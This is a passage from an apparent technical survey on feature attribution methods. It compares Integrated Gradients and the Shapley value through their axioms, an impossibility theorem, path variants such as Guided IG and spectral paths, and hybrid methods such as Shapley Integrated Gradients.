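Supporters of each method have tried to settle the question by proving that only their method satisfies a given set of axioms, but several of the early proofs were faulty.

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two uniqueness results in 2017. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. In 2020 Sundararajan and Najmi offered one list of axioms for the Shapley value and another for IG. Both lists contain linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, and both treat completeness as part of the problem. Adding demand monotonicity is supposed to leave only the Shapley value, and adding proportionality is supposed to leave only IG.

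The claim about path methods and both of the 2020 results rely on theorems from cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that these theorems don't carry over to attribution. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the cost, and no one's share is negative. A model's output can fall as a feature rises, so attribution has to allow negative credits, which admits methods that the original theorems exclude. Their counterexample takes the product $x_1 x_2$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 0)$, and integrates along a path that goes up to $(0, 1)$, across to $(1, 1)$ and back down to $(1, 0)$. This gives 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ starts and ends at zero and the product never falls as either feature rises. The method satisfies all the stated axioms, but no average of paths that never move backward could give a negative credit here.

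Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, identified a separate flaw in the claim about symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and any curve in the rest. Their own curve is meant never to turn back, but for the input $(1, 3)$ it first takes $x_1$ below its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a curve without this defect, on which feature $i$ has covered the fraction $t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$ of the distance from its baseline to its input at stage $t$. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$ this is the curve $(t, 3t^9)$. For the minimum of two ingredients, it gives about 0.13 to the first and 0.87 to the second, nearly the reverse of IG's 1 and 0, without violating symmetry. Lerma and Lucas still recommend the straight line as the simplest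 path that preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the borrowed results by adding non-decreasing positivity, which restores a cost-sharing condition that had been missing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved corrected theorems in 2025. The table lists these theorems for smooth models and the corresponding result for the Shapley value, which follows from the repaired link to cost sharing.

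| Assumptions | What satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Every average over paths that never turn back |
| A single path that never turns back, symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | IG |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | IG |
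| Credit for each polynomial term in proportion to its exponents, and credits for Taylor polynomials that approach those for the function | IG |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity | Shapley value |

The first row includes both methods, so the extra assumption in each of the other rows is what matters. In the second row, the proof rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. All features then have the same baseline value and the same input value, so symmetry forces them to move together. The proof excludes the Shapley value only because it assumes a single path from the start. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that assumption on the grounds that one path takes less computation, which is a good reason to use one path but not evidence that its credits are right.

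Symmetric monotonicity is a more substantial assumption. If one function's slope in one feature is nowhere greater than another function's slope in another feature, the axiom requires that the first feature get no more credit per unit of change than the second. For example, the slope of $x_1 x_2^2$ in $x_1$ and the slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$ both equal $x_2^2$ everywhere. When both features go from 0 to 1, the axiom therefore requires equal credit for $x_1$ in the first function and $x_2$ in the second. IG gives 1/3 in each case, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 in the first and 1/3 in the second. Anyone who thinks credit should follow from the model's slopes has a reason to prefer IG, but someone who cares only about what happens when whole features are present or absent has no reason to accept the axiom.

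The exponent rule in the fifth row is nearly circular, because it is the rule IG follows for polynomials. That result also holds only where the Taylor series converges.

None of these theorems shows that either the Shapley value or IG gives the correct credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude the same about their own results, writing that "it is unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

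### Features without natural axes

In the examples so far, the features (price, side length, income) were given. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, also attribute outputs to activations, the numbers that a hidden layer passes on. A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe in many coordinate systems. In 2024, interpretability researchers argued that if no system is more natural than the others, an attribution should not depend on which one we pick. This argument favours IG.

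For the product of three activations $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, IG and the Shapley value both give 1/3 to each activation, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ together get 2/3. Rotating the axes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $p = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$. The function becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(p^2 - q^2)\,x_3$, and $q$ is zero at the input. IG gives 2/3 to $p$, nothing to $q$ and 1/3 to $x_3$, so the joint credit is unchanged. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to $p$ and 1/2 to $x_3$, so the joint credit falls to 1/2, even though the rotation has no effect on the network.

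A straight line is the same in every linear coordinate system, but the edges of the box turn with the axes. The argument also claims to rule out every average of paths that never turn back, except the straight line itself. If one axis points from the baseline to the activation vector, only that coordinate changes, so it should get all the credit. For any path that leaves the line, one can construct a function for which the path gives credit to another direction, even though the activation vector has not moved in that direction.

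This is a good reason to prefer IG where the axes are arbitrary, but not for pixels or incomes, whose axes have meaning. The axes inside a network are not always arbitrary either, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a natural set of axes. The argument also covers only linear changes of coordinates, since squaring a coordinate changes IG's credits, as it did for the plot of land.

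The axiom also implies that, for any single input, the direction that mattered is always the one in which the activation vector points, which reveals little about how the network works. Finding directions that a network reuses requires combining attributions over many inputs. The proposal does this by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but the combined figures no longer satisfy completeness.

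The main objection is to completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output. One sceptic sees no need for this requirement, or for the slope at the baseline to affect attributions, and doubts that any sensible method can achieve completeness. The reply is that without some such constraint, the numbers have no fixed scale and hardly count as attributions. If the objection is right, it applies to the Shapley value as much as to IG.

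### An impossibility result for both methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem that supports this doubt about completeness. The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether or not raising a certain feature would raise the output, or whether or not small changes in it have any effect. If the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, and the class of possible models is rich enough, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. IG and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and linearity, and ordinary neural networks are rich enough.

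Two models with a single feature can give it the same attribution even if they respond differently to small changes in the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 1 in both cases. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's, if the second model's decline continues. The attribution depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the input. Nor does a zero attribution show that the feature has no effect, since a function can rise and then return to its starting value. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion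 had no effect on patients' survival.

With only one feature there is no interaction, and IG and the Shapley value are identical. The choice of path therefore does not cause the failure, and replacing IG with the Shapley value would not fix it.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which the user's test must work for every model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a simple family, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution's sign differs from the slope's for at least a quarter of the models.

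They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit approval and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They checked the attributions against the networks' outputs as one feature varied by up to 10% of its range in either direction. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Their version of SHAP averages over training data instead of using one baseline, but the theorem covers both versions. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

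They advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. Suppose a network's output cannot change faster than its inputs do, and a user suspects that it relies on ten watermark pixels. If a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs on altered inputs would detect this with over 90% probability. The test would produce no false alarms.

Schut and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the broader conclusion that completeness and linearity make a method useless. Their own method satisfies both axioms and does well on deletion scores, which measure how fast a model's output drops as the top-ranked features are removed. They argue that the axioms limit performance on some tasks but not others.

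### Which question each credit answers

The Shapley value correctly measures how much each feature adds on average when whole features are added to the baseline in random order. This measure suits features that are naturally present or absent, such as whether an applicant has a guarantor or whether a patient takes a drug. For such features, IG's intermediate values may have no meaning, and its credits are wrong if a user reads them as these average contributions, so the argument against IG succeeds here.

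IG correctly answers a different question, which is how much of the change in output comes through each feature when all features grow from baseline to input in fixed proportion. This suits quantities that scale together, such as the ingredients a factory uses as it expands production, or the usage of customers who share the cost of a telephone service. The Shapley value is the wrong choice in these cases because it counts combinations that never arise, such as one ingredient at full quantity and none of the other.

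Many practical questions match neither description. To find out what would happen if one feature returned to its baseline, one can make that change and run the model. For the minimum at $(1, 3)$, returning either feature to its baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0. These two effects add up to 2, but the output is 1, so no method that satisfies completeness can report them both.

A manager deciding which ingredient to order more of needs the slope at the input, which is 1 for the first ingredient and 0 for the second. IG gives the same figures here, but only because the slopes of the minimum do not change along a straight path from zero. For the one-feature model that rises to 2 and falls back to 1, IG gives a credit of 1, while the slope at the input is −2.

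## Unrealistic inputs: where each path evaluates the model

A model's output is most trustworthy near its training data, which is the main practical argument for the straight path. The Shapley value uses the model's output at the corners of the box, which mix input values with baseline values. When features are correlated, these mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The baseline is a flat of 40 square metres with 2 rooms, and the input is a house of 300 square metres with 10 rooms. The other two corners are a 40-square-metre flat with 10 rooms and a 300-square-metre house with 2. The midpoint of the straight path is an ordinary house of 170 square metres with 6 rooms. No training example was close to the 10-room flat, but the model still returns a price for it, and the Shapley value depends on that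 price as much as on the output at any other corner.

When Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG with the Shapley value in 2017, they speculated that such mixtures could distort attributions, but they did not test this.

### An experiment with two correlated features

Besides their argument from Stokes' theorem, Ward and colleagues ran an experiment on this question in 2020. They drew 600 training points from two Gaussian clusters of 300 points each, with centres at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Both clusters extend twice as far along the diagonal as across it, so a high $x_1$ usually comes with a high $x_2$. Each point belongs to class 1 or class 2, and the probability of class 2 is

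$$P(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\big(8\,[x_2 - g(x_1)]\big), \qquad g(x_1) = 1 - x_1 - \big(4(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^{11}.$$

When $x_1$ is near 1/2, the eleventh power is close to zero, so the border between the classes is roughly the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and both features matter equally. When $x_1$ is well below 1/4 or well above 3/4, the power is very large and $x_1$ alone decides the class. Few of the 600 points show this, because most points with a high $x_1$ also have a high $x_2$ and would be in class 2 under either rule.

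The model was an ExtraTrees classifier, an ensemble of decision trees with partly random splits. Ordinary IG does not work on decision trees, so Ward and colleagues used Generalized Integrated Gradients, which follows the same straight path and, at each jump in the output, credits the feature whose threshold the path crosses. They were testing their own group's method, as all three worked at the company Zest AI and had helped introduce Generalized Integrated Gradients in 2019.

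They explained 20 class 2 points on the diagonal, using all 600 training points as baselines and averaging the results. They then added 25, 100 and 200 background points, spread at random over the whole area, and retrained the classifier each time. The added points never served as baselines.

| Background points | Shapley credit | Straight-path credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly equal for both features | Nearly equal for both features |
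| 25 | $x_1$ begins to get more | A smaller shift towards $x_1$ |
| 100 | $x_1$ gets more than 2 times as much as $x_2$ at some points | Little further change |
| 200 | $x_1$ gets up to about 6 times as much as $x_2$ | Still fairly stable |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to where the paths run. The clusters are about 500 times as dense at the middle of the diagonal as at the corner $(1, 0)$, so a few new points near that corner can change the classifier's output there, and with it the Shapley value. The straight path stays where hundreds of points already determine the output.

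They conclude that neither algorithm is simply better, and that the Shapley value is the right choice when switching whole features makes sense for the problem. When nothing else decides the choice, they recommend the straight path because it usually stays closer to the data. Their evidence for this is one artificial function of two features, which they chose to show the difference between the paths.

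### Did the Shapley value go wrong?

However, retraining in this experiment produced a different classifier each time, with different outputs away from the diagonal, and a method meant to describe the model should reflect those differences.

The formula for $P$ supports the reply, since it shows what the classifier was learning to approximate. The true probability of class 2 is practically 0 at $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and practically 1 at $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so switching $x_1$ always changes the class and switching $x_2$ never does. For a perfect model, with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, the Shapley value would give all the credit to $x_1$. The straight path would give about half to each feature, because it crosses the border between the classes at $(1/2, 1/2)$, where the two slopes are equal.

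With more background points, the classifier got closer to the true pattern, and the Shapley values got closer to the credits for that pattern. A ratio of 6 is nearer to the Shapley value of a perfect model than a ratio of 1. The straight-path credits were stable partly because they do not reflect what the classifier had learned about the corners. Someone who saw only those credits would not learn that $x_1$ alone decides the class over much of the range.

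The objection still has some force for the classifier trained on 600 points. Its Shapley values were equal because the trees happened to extend the pattern symmetrically into the empty corners, and that extrapolation did not match reality. The Shapley values described the classifier correctly, but they partly reflected how it extrapolated without data. Ward and colleagues add that a smooth, more flexible model might extrapolate much worse.

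How much unrealistic inputs matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor checking how a lending model would treat unusual applicants needs to know what the model does at the corners, whatever the cause of that behavior. But an applicant with an ordinary combination of income and debt has less reason to accept an explanation that depends on the model's output for combinations that never occur.

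### Unrealistic points on the straight path

The straight path avoids unrealistic corners but can still pass through other unrealistic points. Between a black baseline and a photograph, every image on the path is a dimmed copy of the photograph, and the first few are almost black. Some researchers argue that a classifier's gradients are unreliable on such images. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) averaged over 100 images and found that IG accumulates most of its credit, ignoring sign, early on the path, far from the actual input.

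With genetic data, the straight path may not exist. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a genetic variant, and a network typically converts each of these values into a learned vector. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) point out in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* that there is no vector for 0.7 copies, so the model has no output or gradient there. IG instead has to follow a straight line between the learned vectors, through points that represent no genotype. Here the edge paths are more realistic than the diagonal, because every corner is a possible genotype, even if nobody in the data has it.

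Odd behaviour in the middle of the box can also distort the credits. Suppose a model's output is zero except for a small Gaussian bump of height 1 on the lower side of the diagonal, halfway between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The bump's centre is one standard deviation from the diagonal. Along the straight path, the output rises and then falls back to zero. But throughout this stretch, the output also slopes upward towards higher $x_1$ and lower $x_2$. IG adds up these sideways slopes and gives about 0.76 to $x_1$ and −0.76 to $x_2$, whereas the Shapley value is zero for both features. IG gives the same credits however narrow the bump is, provided that it stays clear of the corners.

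Murphy and Shrestha call such distortions "shadows". They moved a bump in a circle around the baseline and recorded the attributions at $(1, 1)$, which was always far from the bump. IG's attributions changed substantially as the bump crossed the straight path. SHAP's attributions were also distorted, showing patterns aligned with the axes even for a function that was the same in every direction from the centre. Their method replaces each point on the path with a cloud of random inputs that shrinks towards the actual input, which weakens the shadows but does not remove them.

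### Guided IG: avoiding steep gradients

Researchers were changing the straight path to deal with misleading gradients well before 2026. In 2021, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues at Google tried to explain in *Guided Integrated Gradients* why IG's image maps often credit scattered background pixels. In one example, the classifier's output hardly changed over the last 70% of the straight path, yet the gradients there stayed large. They were nearly perpendicular to the path, as on the side of the bump. Each step then gives large positive credits to some pixels and large negative credits to others, which nearly cancel in the total but remain in the map. Gradients at different steps resemble one another, so a pixel's errors add up along the path.

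Guided IG chooses its path as it goes. At each step it finds the pixels to which the output is least sensitive, usually the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their input values. It moves only these, then recalculates the gradient and chooses again. It leaves pixels with steep slopes until later because their slopes may be gentler by then. Completeness still holds, as it does on any path.

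Guided IG's credits can be far from the Shapley value, as they are for the firm's spending abroad with the exchange rate fixed. At the baseline, where the amount is 4 and the price is 1, the slope is 1 for the amount and 4 for the price, so Guided IG moves the amount to its final value before it moves the price. This is a single edge path, and it credits 1 to the amount and 55 to the price, whereas IG and the Shapley value both give 6.5 and 49.5. If the firm records prices in cents, the price has the smaller slope and moves first, and the credits become 12 and 44. This dependence on units matters less for pixels, which all share one scale.

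The original objection to edge paths applies again when some pixels change while others stay fixed, because the intermediate images mix finished and unfinished pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore offer a version with anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight path that the route must pass through. More anchors keep the route closer to the straight path.

The score measured how well the maps matched regions that people marked in the images, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance.

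| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception network) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did better than IG on photographs and much worse on scans for diabetic eye disease. The measure also gives little information about the model, since an edge detector, which does not use the network, scored 0.610 on the same photographs.

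The Guided IG paper reports another test, which treats the average attribution over all possible paths as correct, and notes that this average is similar to the Shapley value. The test used only loops that start and end at the same image, where the correct credit for every pixel is zero. On the Inception network, Guided IG's squared error was about a quarter of IG's. A method that keeps all credits small will do well on such loops, so the test measures noise rather than agreement with the Shapley value on ordinary inputs.

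### New paths in 2026

Later methods use other paths for similar reasons. *FRInGe* (2026) compares several, including paths through adversarial images, paths from a blurred image to a sharp one, and paths produced by a generative model. The aims are clearest in two other methods from 2026, one designed to reduce noise and the other to make the intermediate points more realistic.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a path that introduces the large structures of an image before the fine detail. For each colour channel, the difference between input and baseline is a grid of numbers, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, and the smaller ones follow with some overlap. If the patterns overlapped fully, the path would be straight.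 The idea is that fine texture often causes erratic gradients, which do less damage once the main shapes are in place.

On ImageNet with ResNet18, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.097 for IG, 0.064 for Guided IG and 0.038 for the spectral path. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other networks, and the spectral path took only about 16% longer than IG. Kim and colleagues state that their mathematical argument for the path does not prove that its attributions are faithful to the model. In a small trial on text, the spectral path did about as well as IG only when the overlap was large.

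The spectral path can also change a pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black and a two-by-two image has three pixels with a brightness of 1 and one black pixel. The largest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of about 0.45, which the second pattern removes. The black pixel can therefore receive credit, whereas IG and the Shapley value give it zero.

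Niwarthana and colleagues (2026) instead choose a path through real cases, similar to the path of most probable transitions between states that Ward and colleagues suggested in 2020. Their method links each person in the training data to the five people with the most similar genotypes. It then finds the shortest chain from a healthy person, who serves as the baseline, to the person whose prediction needs explaining. The path runs straight between the learned vectors of neighbours in the chain. Points between two neighbours still don't represent real people, but each stretch is much shorter than a straight line from the baseline to the person being explained. If no suitable chain exists, the method uses that straight line instead. It averages the results over several healthy baselines.

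One test used a model of Parkinson's disease that combines brain scans with 1,654 genetic variants from 217 people. Gradients on the straight line were on average 2.5 times as large as on the new path, and their variance from step to step was almost ten times as high. The two paths' lists of the 100 most important variants had only 38% in common. When variants were reset one at a time, the new path had a deletion score of 0.39, against 0.48 for IG. A version of SHAP that draws its replacement values from real genotypes also scored 0.39.

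Deletion tests also create unrealistic inputs, so Niwarthana and colleagues invented a trait with 30 known causal variants and measured how well each method found them, on a scale from 0 to 1 where chance is 0.018. With 2,000 people and interacting variants, the new path scored 0.57, SHAP 0.52 and IG 0.31. When the variants acted independently, the new path and IG scored nearly the same, 0.62 and 0.61, as expected without interactions. With 200 people, close to the size of the real study, the scores for interacting variants fell to 0.19 for the new path and 0.11 for IG. The rankings from the real data are therefore weak evidence about any single variant.

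Neither of these methods tries to reproduce the Shapley value. Kim and colleagues do not measure agreement with it, and Niwarthana and colleagues treat SHAP as a competing method. So a better score for a changed path is not evidence that IG went wrong by differing from the Shapley value.

### Path or baseline?

Many of the new methods change both the baseline and the path, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separated the two effects for methods that use image generators. These methods convert a photograph into a matching image of random noise, use that noise as the baseline, and integrate along the curved path the generator takes from the noise back to the photograph.

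Kavak and Wachinger replaced each curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints. Across three image collections, two classifiers and up to nine measures, they made 48 comparisons for each of two generators. For one generator, the straight line did better in 33 comparisons and the curve in 3. For the other, the straight line did better in 10 and the curve in 13. The remaining comparisons showed no clear difference. Overall, the curves brought no consistent benefit.

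Changing the baseline had a larger effect. The average deletion score was 0.264 for IG with a black baseline and 0.227 for Guided IG. A straight line from a random noise image, without any generator, lowered it to 0.127. Images on that line are photographs covered in static, hardly more realistic than dimmed ones, so greater realism is unlikely to explain the improvement. A more specific weakness of the black baseline is that dark pixels barely change on the way to the input, so they get almost no credit even when they show the object itself.

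The spectral path's advantage also depends on the baseline. Kim and colleagues tested it with several baselines, scoring each method by its result when pixels are added back minus its result when they are deleted. Higher scores are better. With a black baseline, the spectral path scored 0.345 and IG scored 0.156. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline removed most of the gap, with scores of 0.314 and 0.304, even though IG still followed a straight path.

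## Measured differences, and methods between one path and all orderings

In the small tabular models researchers have tested, IG and the Shapley value give fairly similar credits. In an image classifier, the gap between them can be larger than the Shapley values themselves. The Shapley value takes too long to compute for images, so much of the image evidence comes from methods that lie between one straight path and all orderings.

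### Small tabular models

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng and colleagues measured the gap between the two attributions in two simulations. In the first, the true function was a sum of five one-feature functions, such as $x_2^3$ and $\exp(-2x_3)$. They drew 10,000 points with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 2, added random noise to the outputs and fitted a ReLU network. They then computed both attributions for 100 random inputs, using the middle of the range, 0.5, as the baseline for every feature.

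IG and the Shapley value agree exactly on the true function because it is additive. The fitted network only approximates that function, and its units mix the features, so it can contain small interactions that the true function lacks. The gaps between IG and the Shapley value were of similar size for the first three features, smaller for the fifth and much smaller for the fourth. Feng and colleagues judged that these gaps were not substantial.

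In the second simulation, the true function was the sum of eight features plus four interactions. One interaction was the product of the first two features, on which the methods agree. They can disagree on the other three, which were $1.5\,|x_7 + x_8|$, $2\max(x_5, x_6)$ and $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$. The paper shows the gaps only as histograms, but one can work out their scale for the true function. From a baseline of 0.5, no feature can move by more than 1.5, so the gap for $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$ never exceeds about 0.28. For $2\max(x_5, x_6)$, the gap equals the smaller of the two moves if both features move in the same direction, and is zero otherwise. It averages 0.25 and can reach 1.5. IG's total credit to $x_5$ averages 1.5 in absolute value, so the average gap is about a sixth of the credit.

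The gaps were not much larger for the fitted network than for the true function, and Feng and colleagues concluded that the differences are "not excessively big". They still recommend the Shapley value for tabular data, because it also works for decision trees.

Two design choices kept the gaps small. The baseline was in the middle of the range, which halved the longest possible move. With a baseline of −1, the features could move by 3, and the gap for $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$ could reach 2.25, eight times its maximum with the middle baseline. The features were also independent, so every mixture of baseline and input values was an ordinary point within the training range. The simulations therefore leave out the correlated features that made the two methods differ in the experiment by Ward and colleagues.

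Murphy and Shrestha compared IG with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values, on small networks trained on real data. In one test they replaced the 20% of features that had the largest attributions and measured how far the prediction moved, in standard deviations of the target, counting larger moves as better. For bicycle rentals, the prediction moved by 0.85 with KernelSHAP's ranking and 0.64 with IG's. For wine quality, the figures were 1.01 and 0.89, and for Californian house prices they were nearly equal, at 1.02 and 1.01.

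The methods in this comparison differ in their baselines as well as their paths, since SHAP starts from the whole data distribution and IG started from the average input. Murphy and Shrestha also point out that replacement tests favour methods that work by replacing features. With so few features, IG saved no time. On the bicycle data, both methods took one to three milliseconds per prediction.

### Averaging IG over coalitions

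Liu and colleagues, who described IG's path as a shortcut, proposed a remedy in the same paper. Shapley Integrated Gradients (SIG) keeps the straight line but starts it from many different places:

1. Choose a coalition size $k$ between 0 and $n - 1$, and pick $k$ features at random.
2. Build a new baseline in which those features have their input values and the others keep their original baseline values.
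3. Run IG from the new baseline to the input.
4. Repeat this for many coalitions and average the attributions.

One run credits all the features outside the coalition at once, so they don't have to be added one at a time. However, the run continues to the full input, whereas the Shapley value measures the effect of adding a single feature.

With two features, sizes 0 and 1 are equally likely, so half of the runs start at the original baseline and give ordinary IG credits. The other half are split evenly between the two corners where one feature has already moved. In those runs, the feature that has already moved gets no credit, and the other gets all of the remaining change in output.

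| Function and input | IG | Shapley value | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2^2$ at (1, 1) | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 5/12, 7/12 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3/4, 3/4 |

For the first two functions, SIG's credits are halfway between those of IG and the Shapley value because neither feature alone produces any output. For the sum, which has no interaction, IG and the Shapley value give the same credits, but SIG gives each feature only 0.75. SIG's credits total 1.5 instead of 2, so it does not satisfy completeness.

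The missing half unit is the output that the coalitions already produce. A run from a coalition $S$ divides only $f(x) - v(S)$ among the features, so on average the total falls short by the mean of $v(S) - f(x')$. For an additive function of $n$ features, with all sizes equally likely, each feature gets $(n+1)/(2n)$ of its proper credit, which is barely more than half when $n$ is large.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) has a similar shortfall. It starts IG from random points on the straight path, and its total attribution falls short by the average output along the path minus the output at the baseline. For $x_1 + x_2$, with the starting points spread evenly, each feature gets 1/2 instead of 1.

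Liu and colleagues write that they want relative credits, since people usually care more about these than about absolute amounts. For additive functions, SIG preserves the ratios because every credit shrinks by the same factor. For $x_1 x_2^2$, it gives a ratio of 5 to 7, whereas the Shapley ratio is 1 to 1.

### How the printed algorithm draws coalitions

To match the Shapley value, the algorithm should draw each coalition size from 0 to $n - 1$ with equal probability, and the proof in the paper's appendix uses these probabilities. The printed algorithm instead draws size $k$ with a probability proportional to the weight of a single coalition of that size. Because there are few very small or very large coalitions, each has a large weight. With 12 players, a coalition's weight is 1/12 if it has 0 or 11 members, and 1/5,544 if it has five.

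After normalisation, about 89% of the coalitions have size 0 or 11, whereas the Shapley value requires 17%. With 20 players, about 94% have size 0 or 19, instead of the required 10%.

A run from the empty coalition is ordinary IG. A run from a coalition of 11 moves only the twelfth feature, so it measures the effect of removing that feature from the full input. The printed algorithm is therefore mostly a mixture of IG and single-feature removals, and it seldom uses the middle-sized coalitions that make up most of the Shapley average. This problem does not affect the two-feature credits in the table, because both coalition sizes have the same weight there.

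### Tests of Shapley Integrated Gradients

Liu and colleagues compared SIG with exact Shapley values on GridWorld, a simple maze in which an agent moves from square to square. The players are the agent's possible moves, and the worth of a coalition is the highest reward the agent can get from any ordering of those moves. The researchers trained a small network to predict this worth from a list of the available moves. There were four games, two with 12 players and two with 20.

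The test compared each method's ranking of the players with the exact Shapley ranking, using rank correlation. Over ten runs, SIG had a higher average correlation in all four games than IG with an all-zero, an average or a random baseline, and its results varied less.

This is an advantage for ranking, in a setting that suits the Shapley value. A move is either available or not, and the network never trained on anything in between, so the interior of the box has no meaning. But a rank correlation depends only on order, not on the amounts, so it cannot detect the failure of completeness. For these games, Liu and colleagues also first kept a random 40% of all coalitions and drew their baselines from those, so the sizes may not have followed the percentages above.

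It is doubtful that SIG saves time over an exact calculation for games this small. With 12 players, SIG took 55 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for IG with an ordinary baseline. Calculating exact Shapley values requires the output of a tiny network for only 4,096 coalitions.

For photographs, Liu and colleagues treated each block of 80 × 80 pixels as one player. They removed the highest-credit pixels from 500 ImageNet images and recorded how often the classifier's decision stayed the same. SIG's curve was close to those for IG with an all-zero and an average baseline, so this test showed no measurable gain from starting at many coalitions instead of a single point. Tests with 1,000 and 1,500 images gave the same result. The claim that SIG explains images better rests on the researchers' visual impression that its maps follow the outline of a bird or the features of a face more closely.

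### Moving features in random groups

Schut and colleagues found a way to lie between the two methods without losing completeness. Their method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, puts the features in a random order and cuts the order into groups of $m$. The first group moves from baseline to input while everything else stays still, then the second group moves, and so on. Within a group, all features move together along a straight line, and IG divides the credit for that stretch among them. The method then averages over all orders:

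$$a_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{r} \sum_{k} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(z^{r}_{k-1} \to z^{r}_{k}\big),$$

where $z^{r}_{k}$ is the point at which the first $k$ groups of the order $r$ have moved. With groups of one feature, every path is an edge path, and the result is the Shapley value. With a single group of all $n$ features, there is only the diagonal, and the result is IG. Completeness holds for any group size, because every order still gives a full path from baseline to input.

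For the minimum of four features at the input $(1, 2, 3, 4)$, with a baseline of zeros and two groups of two, the output stays at zero until the second group moves, then rises to 1. The smaller feature in that group gets all the credit. That feature is $x_1$ in three of the six possible pairs, $x_2$ in two and $x_3$ in one, so the average credits are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. IG gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the Shapley value gives 1/4 to each.

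Groups can be quite large and still give credits close to the Shapley value. Suppose that features interact only in pairs. If the two features of a pair are in different groups, one moves completely before the other, in either order with equal probability, just as in the Shapley value. If they are in the same group, they move together, as in IG. The chance that they share a group is

$$p = \frac{m - 1}{n - 1},$$

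so each credit is $(1 - p)$ times the Shapley value plus $p$ times the IG credit. For an image of 784 pixels in eight groups of 98, $p$ is about 0.12, and the gap to the Shapley value is an eighth of IG's. The squared error is only about 1.5% of IG's.

Interactions among many features are harder to separate, because their credit fully matches the Shapley value only when each feature involved is in a different group. In the minimum example, $p$ is 1/3, but the gap for $x_1$ falls only from 3/4 to 1/4, and $x_4$ still gets no credit.

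This differs from the small steps of Belahcen and Mussard, which divide each feature's movement and keep the players separate. Murphy and Shrestha use a version of small steps for SHAP, revealing each feature's value in $k$ stages of equal uncertainty and averaging over the possible orders. The axis-aligned distortions in SHAP's attributions faded as $k$ grew, though not completely.

### The cost of one ordering

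Averaging over all orders is impossible for images, so Schut and colleagues sample random orders. For each order, they pick one random point on each group's line and take the gradient there. The estimate is correct on average, but a small sample can violate completeness. For example, if $x$ goes from −2 to 1 in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the only sampled point is −1/2, the slope there is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though the output rises by 1.

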